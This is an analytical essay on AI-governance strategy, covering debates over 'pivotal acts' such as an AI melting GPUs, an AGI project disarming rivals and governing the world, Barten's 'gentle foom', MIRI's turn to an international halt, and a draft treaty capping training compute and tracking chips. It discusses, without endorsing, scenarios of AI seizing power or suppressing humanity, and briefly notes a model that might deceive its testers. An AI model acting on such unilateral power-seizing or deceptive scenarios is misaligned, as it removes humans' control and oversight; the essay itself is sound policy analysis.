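Some critics conclude that a team operating a GPU-melting system would have to become a world government, with its AGI as the source of its power, because it would have to keep the system running. *How sure are we that a “pivotal act” is (can be) safer/more attainable than “flourishing civilizations full of Fun”?* says the AI can either shut itself down after the act or stay and oversee later developments. If it shuts down, people can undo what it did, but if it stays, it will have to do more than the limited task that was supposed to make it easier to align.

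Christiano makes a related objection in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. A laboratory strong enough to restrict everyone's access to powerful computers could also impose any world order it liked, so existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their survival. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret, and how forcefully governments would respond to the possibility.

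Christiano concedes that it would be historically unusual for governments to restrict AI enough through ordinary policy. He still gives this a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives to human survival by any route. He thinks someone would need extreme confidence about the details of politics to prefer a takeover by AI to ordinary political influence, and that Yudkowsky doesn't know enough about government to justify that confidence.

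The first AGI project might become a world government even if nobody had planned a pivotal act. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a working note from the research group Forethought, argues that if alignment is achievable, whoever runs the project decides what its AGI will obey, and that if AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, the project could automate nearly the whole economy, build an army and disarm every other power without bloodshed. The project alone would then decide whether to give the power back. How likely this is depends on how fast and how concentrated the progress is, which nobody knows yet.

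According to Forethought, a private company is the least likely to end up governing the world through an AGI project, because its own government starts out far stronger and can seize control of it. A coalition of governments is the most likely, since it would have more military power, could include the whole chip supply chain and would face fewer opponents. But a coalition is also less likely to turn into a dictatorship, because the other members can resist one that becomes authoritarian. Forethought therefore thinks that if an AGI project may end up governing the world, it is better for a coalition of democracies to run it than a company or a single state. The arrangement should be openly temporary, and members should be obliged to renegotiate it after some years, as with the agreement that founded the satellite consortium Intelsat. Countries outside the coalition should receive large benefits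 and credible guarantees of their sovereignty. Otherwise they might steal the AI, neglect safety in order to catch up, or attack.

Some object that a pivotal act would give a few people too much control over the future. Soares agrees that those people must not decide how it goes, and says they should end the immediate danger and then hand the larger decisions to some process that leaves room for moral progress. He thinks it would be a tragedy if any modern society fixed its present values forever, just as it would have been if the Romans had fixed theirs two thousand years ago. He is fairly optimistic that a group able to align a superintelligence would understand this, because it would have to be unusually competent and the alignment researchers he knows already take the problem seriously.

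This describes what good people should do with the power, but gives everyone else little reason to trust them. The researchers who think carefully about handing it over may not be the people who control the AI when the time comes, and a chief executive might outwit or ignore the board. Outsiders need a check that works even if the leaders have bad intentions. Forethought's coalition offers one, but it requires bringing in several governments, which makes the plan somewhat closer to Critch's pivotal process.

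Another answer is to choose a gentler act. One proposal resembles Arbital's example of the fifty simulated researchers, but uses thousands of copies of the best thinkers. They could monitor AGI projects everywhere and intervene only where something dangerous was about to happen, without the large-scale destruction of property that melting chips would involve. But the copies would still watch the whole world and decide which projects may continue, which is much of what a government does.

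### One heroic act or many changes

The critic who compared AI safety to the safety of nuclear power plants also challenged defenders of pivotal acts to name one from the past three billion years. Bensinger thought this argument was weak because AGI has no close precedent. He argued that AGI destroys the world by default, and that no smooth process leads from 2022 to a good future without major, deliberate actions.

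The critic argued that this claim is very strong and probably false if it means that no gradual path to safety exists. If it means that humanity won't follow such a path without a serious effort, it is plausible, but the effort might consist of many modest changes, none of which looks important at the time. The critic also thought that the concept encourages people to divide continuous things in two. People who sort actions into pivotal and useless will soon sort AI systems into strong ones that can perform the act and weak ones that can't, and then assume that a tool for understanding weak systems won't help with strong ones.

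Christiano also considers the idea of a pivotal act misguided, because aligned AI could reduce the danger in several ways at once. It could speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and use up what he calls "free energy", the unused opportunities that a hostile AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. No single contribution has to be decisive. He thinks that looking for a decisive one leads to unrealistic stories about the future and a mistaken idea of what AI companies should do.

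A participant in the earlier discussion defended the concept on narrower grounds, arguing that many plans sound somewhat helpful but wouldn't end the period of danger, and might not even if people carried out all of them. It is therefore worth asking how a plan leads to safety, whether through one act or a combination of smaller ones. That question is probably the most useful part of the idea. Christiano's proposals have to pass the same test, since better alignment research would not by itself restrain an unwilling developer.

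*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* explains why gradual improvement might fail even after researchers solve alignment. If nobody stops AGI from spreading, many groups will eventually have self-improving AGI. They then face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each group does better by attacking even though all would do better if none did. They play it only once, because the first attacker can hide, improve its AI exponentially and probably win, so a vicious group would probably defeat peaceful ones that wait.

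The case for a pivotal act depends on attack being much easier than defense. A reader of Critch's first post questioned this assumption, suggesting that a safe AI with a head start could produce vaccines, deter attackers by threatening to shut them down, and help rivals reach agreements. The reader admitted that this leaves out the time a careful project loses to safety work, and later withdrew the comment. The disagreement about attack and defense remains, and it matters because if defense is strong enough, the world can tolerate a few reckless developers and nobody needs to stop every project.

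Events since 2022 give some support to Christiano. By the spring of 2026, developers were using AI heavily in their own research, and AI abilities had risen gradually, without the sudden leap Yudkowsky had warned of. But a gradual rise in ability can still bring a sudden rise in danger, because one model might be just too weak to deceive its testers and the next, only slightly better, might succeed.

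### How much time the act would buy

Thomas Cederborg questions whether stopping all rivals would give anyone enough time to finish the work. In a post collected on LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts* page, he argues that the leading project may have to hurry for reasons of its own, which he calls internal time pressure. The operators might, for example, doubt that they can control their AI for long or continue to trust one another with it.

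He illustrates the problem with a project whose AI permanently stops all competitors and also guarantees that the next AI will pursue exactly the goal its designers choose. Internal pressure forces the designers to launch a sovereign AI very soon, and they have to pick its goal from a list with one bad option among good ones. The bad option adds up everybody's preferences after rescaling them so that each person's vary by the same amount. It sounds fair but has a flaw that nobody has noticed. Under this AI, people would live long, pleasant lives and never object as humanity dwindled to nothing over a few dozen generations.

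The designers have added a safeguard, a simulated human judge who can veto the outcome. But the judge turns out to be an anxious person who doesn't like to object when everyone seems happy, so humanity's survival depends on somebody finding the flaw in the little time left. Cederborg concludes that researchers should start studying now which goals are safe, and not count on a pivotal act to give them time later.

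One reader objected that an act which doesn't buy ample time is not pivotal by definition. Another replied that Arbital's example of fifty simulated researchers counts as pivotal, although the researchers might still fail. Cederborg changed his title, in which he had written that a pivotal act AI might not buy much time. The dispute over the word doesn't affect his argument that a project which has planned only how to stop its rivals might succeed and then have to choose the future of humanity within months.

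Other critics think the pivotal act is an attempt to solve a political problem with technology. Preventing people from building AGI means restricting their freedom. A majority can agree on the restrictions and enforce them on the minority, or a minority can impose them with overwhelming force. One commenter described the pivotal act as a polite name for the second method. A pivotal act requires a weapon, even if the weapon kills nobody, and people don't like having a weapon pointed at them, even when its owner says it is for their own good.

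A defender replied that the political alternative might also be harsh, since governments might need authoritarian-looking controls to stop people from pooling ordinary home computers for a training run. The commenter agreed and called it a choice between bad options. The technology therefore cannot remove the political conflict, and governments may still need coercion even if they agree to a halt. Another reader treated technical and political ability as partial substitutes. A person who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and a ruler of the whole world would need no AI. Any realistic plan lies somewhere in between, and the less it has of one ability, the more it needs of the other. Critch welcomed this framing.

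### The 2025 revival

In August 2025, Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about AI risk, tried to defend the idea of a pivotal act by changing its purpose. His essay, *What an aligned ASI that is about to foom should do*, is about an artificial superintelligence (ASI) on the verge of "foom", or extremely rapid self-improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5 had just disappointed many people, and some were returning to an older scenario in which one AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful using fairly little hardware. So far, however, training the leading models has taken more and more computing power.

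Barten thought that earlier versions concentrated on hardware and neglected people. After losing their GPUs, people would want to build new ones, and if nobody had explained the ban to them, they would rebel against it. The AI would have to suppress humanity permanently, which he considered the real content of the act, though its proponents hadn't said so. Destroying GPUs would then be only one of many methods available to it.

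Barten proposed a "gentle foom" instead. The superintelligence demonstrates what it can do, tells the public that a later one could kill everyone, and explains that regulating AI and its hardware would prevent this. It harms nobody, tries hard not to break laws or damage property, and then switches itself off, leaving people to decide what to do next. Barten also opposed aligning a superintelligence to any particular set of values, because it would impose them on those who disagreed.

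One commenter had understood a pivotal act as a way to gain time when nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, so that people can find out. The reply was that without any alignment everyone would die at once, so the act requires at least enough alignment to prevent that. Barten's version still requires a great deal of alignment, because his AI has to become enormously powerful, influence the opinions of billions of people without manipulating them, and accept being shut down, the property MIRI had failed to capture in its mathematics.

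After the AI is gone, the political problem is much the same as before. Governments would have far better evidence of the danger, but also of the power a superintelligence would give them, and some might race to build another. Demonstrating earlier and weaker systems to outsiders, as Critch suggests, could provide some of the same evidence with much less risk. Barten's argument is therefore more convincing as a criticism of the older plan than as a reason to build a superintelligence.

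### Which objections also apply to a halt by governments

A halt enforced by governments resembles Critch's pivotal process, since many states would each carry out part of it, and it avoids most of the harms he attributes to intending a pivotal act. Governments can propose it openly and accept the same terms as everyone else, and countries that comply don't have to fear that the proposer's AI will rule them. Inspectors who close data centers under a treaty don't need to be willing to break the law. Some of the fear returns if the proposers threaten countries that have not agreed. Developers might also rush to finish their largest training runs before the halt begins.

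The world-government objection partly applies to a halt too. A halt must cover every country with enough chips, including those that would rather stay out, so somebody needs authority over all of them. But the enforcers would have only ordinary police and armies, so other states could resist them if they abused that authority. A halt is therefore less dangerous than a pivotal act in the wrong hands, but also easier to break. Critics still argue that it would enable authoritarian rule.

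Christiano's preference for many small improvements gives one reason to oppose a halt. He expects researchers to learn a lot about alignment from experiments on actual AI systems, and they would learn less if developers stopped building more capable ones. Someone who, like Critch, expects safety to come from many institutions acting together has less reason to object to a halt.

The problem of time is at least as serious for a halt. After a pivotal act, the operators would have an AI that they had managed to align for one demanding task. A halt begins without such an AI, so the researchers may need longer. Elections, lobbying and the temptation to resume development put the governments protecting them under internal time pressure too, although these governments can renew the halt without first choosing a goal for a sovereign AI.

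A halt leaves the problem political rather than technical. Its proponents have to persuade governments, which supporters of the pivotal act had thought was hopeless. They also have to answer the questions Yudkowsky put to Critch in 2022 about who will monitor the world's computers, what will happen to countries that refuse, and who will control the enforcers.

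## Why the proponents turned to governments, and what they asked for in 2023

In February 2023 Yudkowsky still thought it was hopeless to expect governments to stop AI. Five weeks later he wrote in TIME magazine asking them to do it, and by January 2024 MIRI had made an international halt its main objective.

### From "death with dignity" to a public appeal

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published an essay on LessWrong arguing that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem. He suggested that people working on it should try to help humanity "die with dignity". The date made some readers wonder whether he meant it. A colleague later explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that only the title, which announced this as MIRI's new strategy, and the final answer were jokes.

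He measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so a project that doubles the odds adds one unit of dignity however low they were before. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 percent adds about as much as raising it from 50 to 67 percent, although the first saves humanity in one more case out of a thousand and the second in one more out of six. He wasn't telling anyone to give up. Someone who expects to fail can still use this measure to choose between plans, which helps explain how MIRI could later devote itself to a policy that it thought would probably not work.

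The essay contained little about politics, but Yudkowsky decided to speak more openly. For years he had tried not to frighten people because they might do something foolish, and he could not see that this had helped.

In *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an episode of the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless released on 20 February 2023, Yudkowsky said he was taking something like a sabbatical and had no winning strategy. When a host asked what he would do with complete control over AI research for the rest of the decade, he began by saying he would shut down all the large GPU clusters. He already had the core of his later proposal, but he didn't see how real governments could ever arrive at it.

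Yudkowsky used laundry detergent to illustrate the difficulty. He imagined that a large enough pile of it would end the world, that smaller piles produced gold, and that nobody could calculate the fatal amount. Governments would then have to control a common product everywhere, including in countries whose rulers only wanted the gold. Politicians might listen if every scientist had calculated the same limit, but AI has no agreed limit. He concluded that any hope had to come from a technical solution, because technical problems can at least be solved in principle. He thought that people who hoped for a political solution had not understood the technical problem.

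In March, friends told Yudkowsky that when people outside the AI industry first heard that AI might kill everyone, they tended to say that maybe nobody should build it. He wrote that this gave him "a tiny flash of hope", because it was saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years. OpenAI had also just released GPT-4, which did very well on standardized tests designed for humans.

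### The proposal in TIME

Yudkowsky wrote the article in response to an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky respected the signatories and thought their pause would be better than nothing, but he didn't sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

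His article in TIME, published on 29 March, suggested that making superintelligence safe enough not to kill everyone could easily take thirty years. The following January, MIRI (2024) reported in its strategy update a poll of most of its researchers, whose median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. If both figures were right, AGI would arrive about twenty years before the safety work was finished, and a six-month pause would close about a fortieth of that gap. Both figures are guesses, but even if the work took half as long, six months would not be nearly enough.

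Yudkowsky therefore asked for an indefinite moratorium on new large training runs. It had to be worldwide, since one country's restraint would not stop developers elsewhere. He allowed that the United States might begin alone, but only if China could see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage. He refused any exception for governments or militaries, partly because an exempt military would appear to its rivals to be building a weapon. Also, if the danger comes from the AI itself, a military training run is as lethal as a company's.

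He also wanted to close all existing large GPU clusters. He had told the Bankless hosts that people could run ChatGPT any number of times without ending the world, so he was worried about what developers would train next rather than the products already in use. But developers often use the same kinds of chips to train new models and run existing ones, and he did not explain which services could continue.

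Smaller training runs could continue under a ceiling on computing power, which governments would lower as algorithms improved. Suppose better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year, and the ceiling starts at 100 units. If the ceiling stayed at 100, a developer could build a model after five years that would have needed 3,200 units at the start. To prevent any increase in ability, governments would have to lower the ceiling to about 3 units. By then many more organizations would own enough hardware to break the rule, so enforcers would have to watch more people as the moratorium went on. Yudkowsky didn't propose a number for the ceiling or a rate at which it should fall.

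Governments would enforce all this by tracking every GPU sold and immediately making agreements with one another to keep the prohibited work from moving abroad. They would also have to be willing to destroy a rogue data center by force, a proposal that became the most controversial part of the article. Yudkowsky wanted diplomats to present the arrangement as a matter of common survival and to treat anyone who talked about winning an arms race as a fool.

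Yudkowsky said that if he had complete freedom to write the laws, he might make an exception for AIs trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, as long as developers did not train them on text from the internet or to the point where they could talk or plan. This resembles his earlier interest in AIs that are superhuman at one subject and have no goals in the wider world. The exception would preserve some of the medical benefits of AI, but inspectors would have to check what each AI had learned from and what it could do, which is harder than measuring how much computation went into it. He said he would drop the exception immediately if it complicated the negotiations.

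One of the first objections was that a ban would sacrifice medical progress. A participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that if only advanced AI can stop people from dying of old age, a thirty-year ban would lead to at least 1.9 billion deaths. By that figure, going ahead would lead to fewer expected deaths than a ban if the risk of AI killing all eight billion people were below about 24 percent. But the argument assumes that AI would end deaths from old age quickly and with certainty. If AI had only a one-in-four chance of doing so, the risk would have to be below about 7 percent, and lower still for anyone who also counts people not yet born. The objection is therefore strong for someone who puts the risk at 1 percent, as another participant did, but weak for Yudkowsky, who thinks the risk is far higher.

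Others supported both appeals. One reader planned to sign the six-month letter to build momentum, and suggested a second letter in which laboratories and governments would promise to stop only if a critical mass of the others did too. Yudkowsky writes in the article that researchers who fear a catastrophe carry on because they assume the work would continue without them. A conditional promise suits their situation because they would lose little by making it if nobody else joined.

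In notes he added over the next two days, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not expect governments to adopt the proposal. He called it a horrible last resort and said he had spent twenty years looking for alternatives. He thought adoption would be impossible if every country had to sign voluntarily, but he imagined that a coalition of powerful states might decide to adopt the proposal and impose it on the rest. He published it because he thought people who sensibly asked whether to stop deserved to hear what stopping would take.

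### MIRI's two reasons

In the strategy update, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, gave two reasons for turning to governments: MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and its efforts to reach the public had gone better than it expected. He also admitted that until recently MIRI had placed much more hope in some solution that relied on aligned AI. Alignment research had made little progress, but MIRI had considered the difficulties of an enforced international agreement so obvious that relying on aligned AI still seemed more promising.

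In 2023, MIRI's view of the public changed more than its view of alignment. Falling hope in alignment cannot by itself explain why MIRI turned to governments that year. Soares had announced the failure of MIRI's main research program in December 2020, and by the spring of 2022 Yudkowsky gave alignment almost no chance. Some of the staff did become more pessimistic after seeing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which made it more plausible to them that someone could build a lethal AGI with few or no new algorithms.

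A commenter on LessWrong illustrated the logic with rough numbers. Suppose Yudkowsky had once thought that working on alignment offered a 50 percent chance of survival and working on a ban offered 1 percent, and that he later changed these to 1 and 5 percent. A ban then became the better choice, although it would still probably fail. On these numbers, both changes were necessary. A more receptive public alone would have raised the ban's chance to 5 percent, still far below alignment's 50 percent, and a loss of hope in alignment alone would have left both approaches at 1 percent.

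Another commenter objected that well before 2023 Yudkowsky already gave alignment far less than a 50 percent chance of success, and was told that the earlier numbers described his views in about 2015. Comparing the numbers this way also makes the two approaches look like rivals, although a ban could give alignment researchers the time they lack. MIRI wanted a ban partly for this reason, and continued to fund some alignment research.

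There was modest evidence that the public had become more receptive. Harlan Stewart wrote in MIRI's April 2024 newsletter that Yudkowsky's article had been the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and had led to worried questions at a White House press briefing. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warned publicly about the danger, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In December 2023, Bourgon attended a US Senate forum where Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking each guest how likely a doomsday scenario was.

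All of this shows that influential people had become willing to discuss extinction, but not that they would close a profitable industry to prevent it. The heads of the three companies kept building AI after signing the statement. MIRI itself said that policy efforts of this kind were "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to succeed.

Some readers rejected the pessimism about alignment. One thought researchers might solve the problem within ten years, because perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach, and many of those shared the same assumptions. The reader compared them to late nineteenth-century physicists, for whom progress had seemed impossible because they were all using the wrong concepts. Those physicists spent decades looking for the ether, a substance thought to carry light, until Einstein showed that they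 didn't need it.

This is a good argument for supporting more people with unusual ideas, but a weaker one against a halt, because nobody can predict when such a breakthrough will come and a halt would give people longer to find one. In practice, new research and policy work compete for money and talent, and this reader worried that the turn to policy was drawing both away from research.

Another reader worried that if MIRI told everyone alignment is extremely hard and researchers then seemed to make progress, the public might stop listening to MIRI's other warnings, even if the progress was illusory. A member of MIRI's staff answered that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people ought to trust it less if alignment turns out to be easy. The staff member also said they would be much less eager for government intervention if alignment were likely to succeed in time. So MIRI's case for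 a halt depends on its pessimism about solving alignment in time, even though the political change determined when it began to make that case.

### The off switch

Where governments were not ready to stop, MIRI asked them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided this was necessary. MIRI (2024) said in its May communications strategy that governments and AI companies would create the switch by setting up international controls on computing power strong enough to halt any dangerous development, along with simple procedures for using them.

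The main benefit of preparing an off switch in advance is speed. Suppose an accident persuades governments to act eighteen months before someone would otherwise complete a lethal AI. They will be too late if they still need three years to register the chips, train inspectors and agree on rules, but if they have already done this, they only have to give the order. An off switch is also easier for people who doubt the danger to support. A politician who thinks there is a 5 percent chance of catastrophe might refuse to close an industry but agree to prepare for closing it.

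Someone still has to use the switch in time. Yudkowsky had warned in TIME that a laboratory might cross a critical threshold without noticing. MIRI thought no one could demonstrate AI's most worrying abilities until it was too late. On this view, governments might have a working switch but never receive a clear enough signal to use it.

Bourgon hoped that a major disaster short of extinction might provide the signal, and that officials could then build on the groundwork already in place. Yudkowsky had predicted on Bankless that a superintelligence would kill everyone before weaker AIs had killed a million people. He also doubted that governments would learn much from a smaller disaster, since COVID-19 had killed about a million Americans without leading to obvious improvements such as ultraviolet lamps to disinfect the air in public places. The off switch is most valuable if a smaller disaster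 does come first and governments respond to it.

The switch would also require most of the same measures as a halt. Rival states would have to let one another count chips and inspect data centers, which they may find as hard to accept as a halt. Developers would continue to improve their algorithms, so governments that used the switch in five years would have to impose a lower cap on computing power than governments that stopped now. But even a partly finished switch would help, because a list of where the chips are is useful under almost any policy.

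### Whether the turn came years late

Ten years before the update, MIRI had instead decided, after consulting more than twenty advisers, to put less effort into public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of friendly AI. A history of the institute in the discussion of Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) quotes this strategy for 2013. MIRI's mission statement of that year also said that it would build a superintelligence with humane goals itself if necessary.

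Critics think the field made a serious mistake over the following decade. One alignment researcher, who included his own work in the criticism, wrote that the field had tried to stop people from building dangerous AI by studying how to build AI, when an ordinary person would have asked governments to ban it. When the public proved fairly receptive to regulation, the field had nothing ready. Another critic recalled that even in early 2023, Yudkowsky thought people working on AI policy were hopelessly naive. Yudkowsky had suggested that they first try to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, to learn how hard politics is.

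The field had arguments for not trying to slow AI down, several of which appear in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Safety advocates had most influence over the most careful developers, mainly in the United States, so slowing those developers down might leave the lead to someone more reckless. Coordination with other countries looked very difficult. According to AI Impacts, some people even thought that faster progress would be safer, because it might be smoother or because safety research is most useful shortly before anyone builds the dangerous system. These arguments may be wrong, but they show that people had considered slowing AI down.

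Defenders also point out that almost nobody would have listened earlier. One argued that before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, most people did not expect general AI so soon, if they thought about it at all, and that nobody could reasonably have expected politicians to care. This is a good reply to the charge that MIRI should have campaigned for a treaty in 2015.

It is a much weaker reply to the charge that the field had nothing ready. Researchers could have studied the chip supply chain, methods of inspection and the wording of a treaty without any public support. Stewart reported in April 2024 that MIRI's new team for such work had two members. It published its draft agreement in November 2025, more than two and a half years after Yudkowsky's article. If the field had begun a few years earlier, governments might have had a detailed proposal to consider in the spring of 2023, when their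 interest was new.

Wei Dai, who had argued against MIRI's plan to build a friendly AI since 2004, makes the broader criticism that the plan was bad even given what people knew at the time, because a small group working quickly and in secret cannot reliably check its own work. He therefore rejects the common excuse that nobody knew how hard alignment would be. He compares the plan with cryptography, where colleagues looking for mistakes in published security proofs have still needed years to discover a false assumption. AI alignment is a harder subject, and a secret project would have had far fewer critics.

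Dai credits Yudkowsky with changing his mind more readily than almost anyone, but thinks it does harm that he sometimes takes years to do so. Yudkowsky first tried to speed up AI, then wanted to build a sovereign AI, and by about 2015 preferred a task AI. Dai considers all three plans seriously mistaken, so he would not assume the next one is right just because Yudkowsky has learned from the others.

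A writer who admitted to partly playing devil's advocate replied to Dai that MIRI's attempt to build a safe AI probably did little to speed up the race, since DeepMind followed very different technical ideas and is unlikely to have feared that MIRI would get there first. The writer thought MIRI's warnings about AI in general may have done more harm by drawing ambitious people to the subject, but that they also helped create the field of alignment. The writer added that any other group, even an official international one, would have faced most of the same problems of secrecy, power and error.

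Another participant thought that nobody should build AGI, but that if someone was going to do it anyway, a team with a real and thoroughly checked solution to alignment might be right to go first. This defends the old plan only for a team that has solved alignment, and no one had. It doesn't justify putting so little effort into treaties in the meantime. Both alignment research and treaties had very uncertain prospects, so it would have been worth having a few people work on treaties in case the research failed.

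### A research institute in politics

MIRI's communications strategy aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Its main audience was policymakers and their staff, followed by their advisers, especially on national security, and the general public. MIRI did not expect to persuade a large majority of AI experts and did not think it needed to.

Friends had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic and to stay close to what politicians would accept. MIRI declined, pointing out that many other organizations already took that approach, and that some of their staff agreed with MIRI in private while saying something milder in public. It thought audiences were tired of political maneuvering and could tell when someone was manipulating them. Above all, it thought that legislators would weaken a moderate proposal into an ineffective compromise, and would pass strong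 enough laws only if they really understood that AI might kill them and their children.

The approach has a clear advantage, since people who hear only a mild version of the demands can't know how much the advocates want. But it seems to underrate what half-convinced politicians can do. A minister who doesn't believe in the extinction risk may still support registering chips because of smuggling or military rivalry, and the register would be useful later. MIRI's own proposal for an off switch is a concession to such people. Frankness and compromise are therefore more compatible than the strategy suggests, provided advocates say plainly which measures they consider insufficient.

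Some supporters thought the tone of the TIME article was unprofessional. But the Existential Risk Observatory measured the article's effect on readers, and one of the group's members described the results as pretty good. It is harder to judge whether concern leads to the right action. Yudkowsky recalled on Bankless that he had once hoped powerful people would finally take notice at a conference on the dangers of AI that Musk attended. It led to OpenAI, which he considered close to the worst possible response. A government convinced that AI is powerful might likewise decide to build it first.

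MIRI also had little experience and few people for the work. Its communications team had two people at the start of 2024, according to its review of that year. In late 2024, a team member told Roko, a forum user who had asked what the institute was doing, that its charity status restricted lobbying and so limited its work in Washington. MIRI relied on allied organizations with more freedom. In its strategy, it admitted that it was new to this work and was probably making mistakes. It had decided not to organize protests or build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities because others were better at both. It was also looking for a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky. During its fundraiser at the end of 2025, MIRI (2025) still told a potential donor that its past offered little basis for judging its plans, apart from Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

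One critic predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research. That would be the worst combination. The danger is greatest if readers accept MIRI's pessimism and conclude that research is pointless, because MIRI's loss of hope in its own methods is only weak evidence about methods it has not tried. But MIRI is a small institute, so moving a few dozen people into policy takes little from a field that large companies also fund, and it may add a good deal to a campaign with few other full-time advocates.

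Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, dissented in a footnote to the strategy update. She agreed that work on policy and communications could help in the short term, but thought MIRI could contribute more through research over a longer period. She wanted it to hire more people for experimental work and to help develop safety standards, including ways of measuring whether an AI meets them. She thought strong technical arguments for scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers at the AI companies were needed more than philosophical arguments for the public. She also expected more from persuading the companies and building a consensus among researchers than from major regulation within the next one to three years.

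MIRI acted on part of her advice without reversing its priorities. By April 2024 she and Peter Barnett formed its new technical governance team, which planned to have five to eight people by the end of the year. According to Stewart, the team would examine weaknesses in the companies' safety policies, advise policymakers, and design rules that could keep working as AI approached and passed human ability.

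## Limiting training runs and tracking chips

In a TIME article, Yudkowsky called for a ceiling on training runs but gave no number. MIRI's technical governance team proposed one in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains a draft agreement of fifteen articles. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body would count chips and review training runs day to day.

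The authors would prefer to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities before training it. The amount of computation used in training is easier to measure. Large training runs also require specialized chips, which are expensive and made in a handful of factories, whereas anyone who has a finished model can copy the file.

### The limits

The draft measures training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP). Governments would ban every run above 10^24 FLOP, which is a trillion trillion operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would not need approval.

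A stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. Governments can't realistically take those copies back, but they can prevent large improvements to them, because such improvements also require many chips.

A developer who wants to train a model in the monitored range must submit the code, the data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site then check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Both sides must approve the run in writing, so each government can veto the other's training runs. The technical body can examine the unfinished model and order a pause if it shows worrying abilities. It may also make exceptions for medicine, self-driving cars and similar uses, even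 above 10^24 FLOP, but either government can veto them.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, has the same numerical limits but is more permissive in the monitored range. Developers report runs in that range to an International Superintelligence Agency with a fifteen-member council. If the agency hasn't replied after thirty days, they may proceed, although it can extend the deadline repeatedly. An overworked agency might therefore let a dangerous run through by default, whereas under the November draft a failure to reply would hold up harmless runs.

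Both drafts also require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, share a fast connection or work together on one job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

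The book gives eight as a clearly safe limit, and Scher still used that number in an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* The authors chose sixteen partly because smaller clusters are harder to find, but they accept that the technical body might have to lower the limit to eight.

The hardware limit supports the limit on training runs by making illegal runs slow. Suppose that each of 16 chips can perform 10^15 operations per second and that a developer uses 40 percent of this capacity. Together they perform

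16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second

Sixteen H100 chips take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they assume 50 percent utilization and a less precise number format that doubles the H100's speed. Under either set of assumptions, someone with 16 undeclared chips could evade the monitoring rule within weeks but would need years to break the ban.

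### How today's models compare

Developers exceeded the proposed ban's training limit long ago. Rahman (2026) collected the table's figures for the first four models in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, and the research group Epoch AI estimated the figures for the other two. The last column shows how long 16 H100s would take to train each model at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

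| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the 10^24 limit | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3 | 7 years |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 | 42 years |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38 | 76 years |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 66 | 130 years |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 150 | 300 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 | 1,000 years |

Some of these numbers are rough. Epoch AI calls its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative and thinks the true number is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 was the largest run with a public estimate as of Epoch AI's last summary in mid-2026. The computation used to train leading language models had been growing about fivefold a year. The first model above 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3, appeared in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about thirty such models by the start of 2027.

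The ban would therefore limit new training to a scale several hundred times smaller than the leading companies have already reached, though people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. They set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and because better algorithms will make a run of 10^24 FLOP more productive. Grok 4 was trained with about 500 times as much compute as the limit allows and did not cause human extinction, so the limit leaves a safety margin of at least 500-fold if training methods don't change.

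### Finding the chips that already exist

Each government would have to find the large clusters on its own territory and convince its rivals that it hasn't hidden any. The largest sites are easier to find because they use so much power. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the waste heat and the transmission lines. One proposal is for inspectors to also visit aluminum smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to check that none has been turned into a secret data center.

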